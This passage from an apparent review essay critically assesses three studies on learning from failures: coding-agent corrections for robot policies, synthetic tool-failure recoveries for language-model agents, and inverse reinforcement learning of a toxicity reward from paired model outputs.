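Other systems concentrate on failures but replace the human demonstrator with software. In *Agentic-Teacher* (Teng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent studies a simulated robot's failed runs and looks for the moment that caused each failure. If the robot drops an object because of an earlier bad grasp, the correction starts before the grasp. The coding agent writes a program that finishes the task from there and revises it until it works. The robot's policy then trains on recordings of these corrections and on its own successful runs.

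The researchers tested this with 50 runs per task on π₀, a pretrained model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions.

| Set of simulated tasks | Before | Trained on its own successes | Trained with corrections too |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 79.4% | 81.4% | 87.8% |
| MetaWorld-10 | 80.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| Three RoboCasa tasks | 0% | Not possible | 30.0% |

The baseline shows that corrections add something to the robot's own successes, which is unsurprising when the robot has few or none. It doesn't show that corrections are better than full demonstrations, because no version received additional full demonstrations instead of corrections. Teng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet completed comparisons at matched cost.

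Their results also show that successful corrections can be poor training data. In one test on LIBERO, a policy trained on the unprocessed recordings never succeeded. Adding small disturbances to the programs' movements raised success to 81 per cent. Removing idle moments and recordings that were a poor fit to the original policy raised it to 95 per cent. Processing only one kind of demonstration in this way could therefore reverse the result of a comparison.

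In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach for language models that call software tools. They inserted tool failures into recorded runs and had GPT-5 write the recoveries, which produced more than 50,000 training examples. With one base model, Gemma 3 12B, an agent trained on these examples completed 78.4 per cent of tasks in a simulated test, compared with 57.4 per cent for an agent trained only on successful runs.

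However, the agent also looked up similar failures and their solutions while it worked. Without the lookup, its task success was 57.3 per cent, no better than the baseline. Of the other three base models, training on recoveries without the lookup helped two and left one below its baseline. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, so the evidence that the recoveries themselves improved task completion is weak.

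Both systems learn only policies. Like the automated helpers in UniIntervene++, the programs and GPT-5 give corrections based on a goal that the researchers supplied, so even a different fitting method couldn't recover a person's reward from these corrections.

### Learning a language model's reward from failures

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. For each of 20,000 prompts, they paired a response from before this training with one from after it and assumed that the later response had the higher reward. Because they know the true reward, they can measure both how useful the learned reward is and how far it is from the true one.

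"Failure" here means a pair that the learned reward ranks wrongly or scores as nearly tied, not a mistake by the language model. The method gives the reward model an extra component that trains only on these pairs and must separate the two items in each by a larger margin. The method finds these pairs either from the learned scores alone or with the help of true toxicity labels.

The table gives the results for the maximum entropy versions on one model. F1 measures how well the reward separates toxic from non-toxic text, with 1 as the best score. The distance is a form of STARC that ranges from 0 to 2.

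| Method | F1 | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failures found with true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failures found from learned scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The version that classified best learned the reward furthest from the true one. The same happened with another fitting objective, which requires a fixed margin between the two responses. In the paper's text, the version without labels is described as closest to the true reward, but in the results table it has the largest distance. The version with true labels came closer to the true reward, but it had information that ordinary IRL lacked, so the improvement can't be attributed to the failures alone.

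A plausible explanation is that the extra margin exaggerates small differences. When the delivery robot's owner flags a failure, the flag tells the learner that the robot lost more than ε. Patel and colleagues' method assumes that the difference between two nearly tied responses is large, though nobody has said so. This assumption can help put responses on the correct side of a threshold while distorting the reward's other values.

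This also weakens the paper's theoretical argument. Patel and colleagues prove that requiring larger margins on failures shrinks the feasible set. But their theory doesn't fix the reward's scale, so any reward that ranks every pair correctly can meet the larger margins if its values are all multiplied by a big enough number. The stricter constraints rule out some reward values, but none of the rankings that the original margins allowed.

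Patel and colleagues also used the learned rewards to retrain a language model. Its toxicity rate was about 6 per cent with a failure-aware reward, 9 per cent with one from ordinary IRL and 4 per cent with the true reward. That is a useful improvement on one task. But both learned rewards came from the same kind of paired outputs, so the experiment tests whether to emphasise difficult examples after collecting them, not whether a person should spend an hour demonstrating only where an agent fails.
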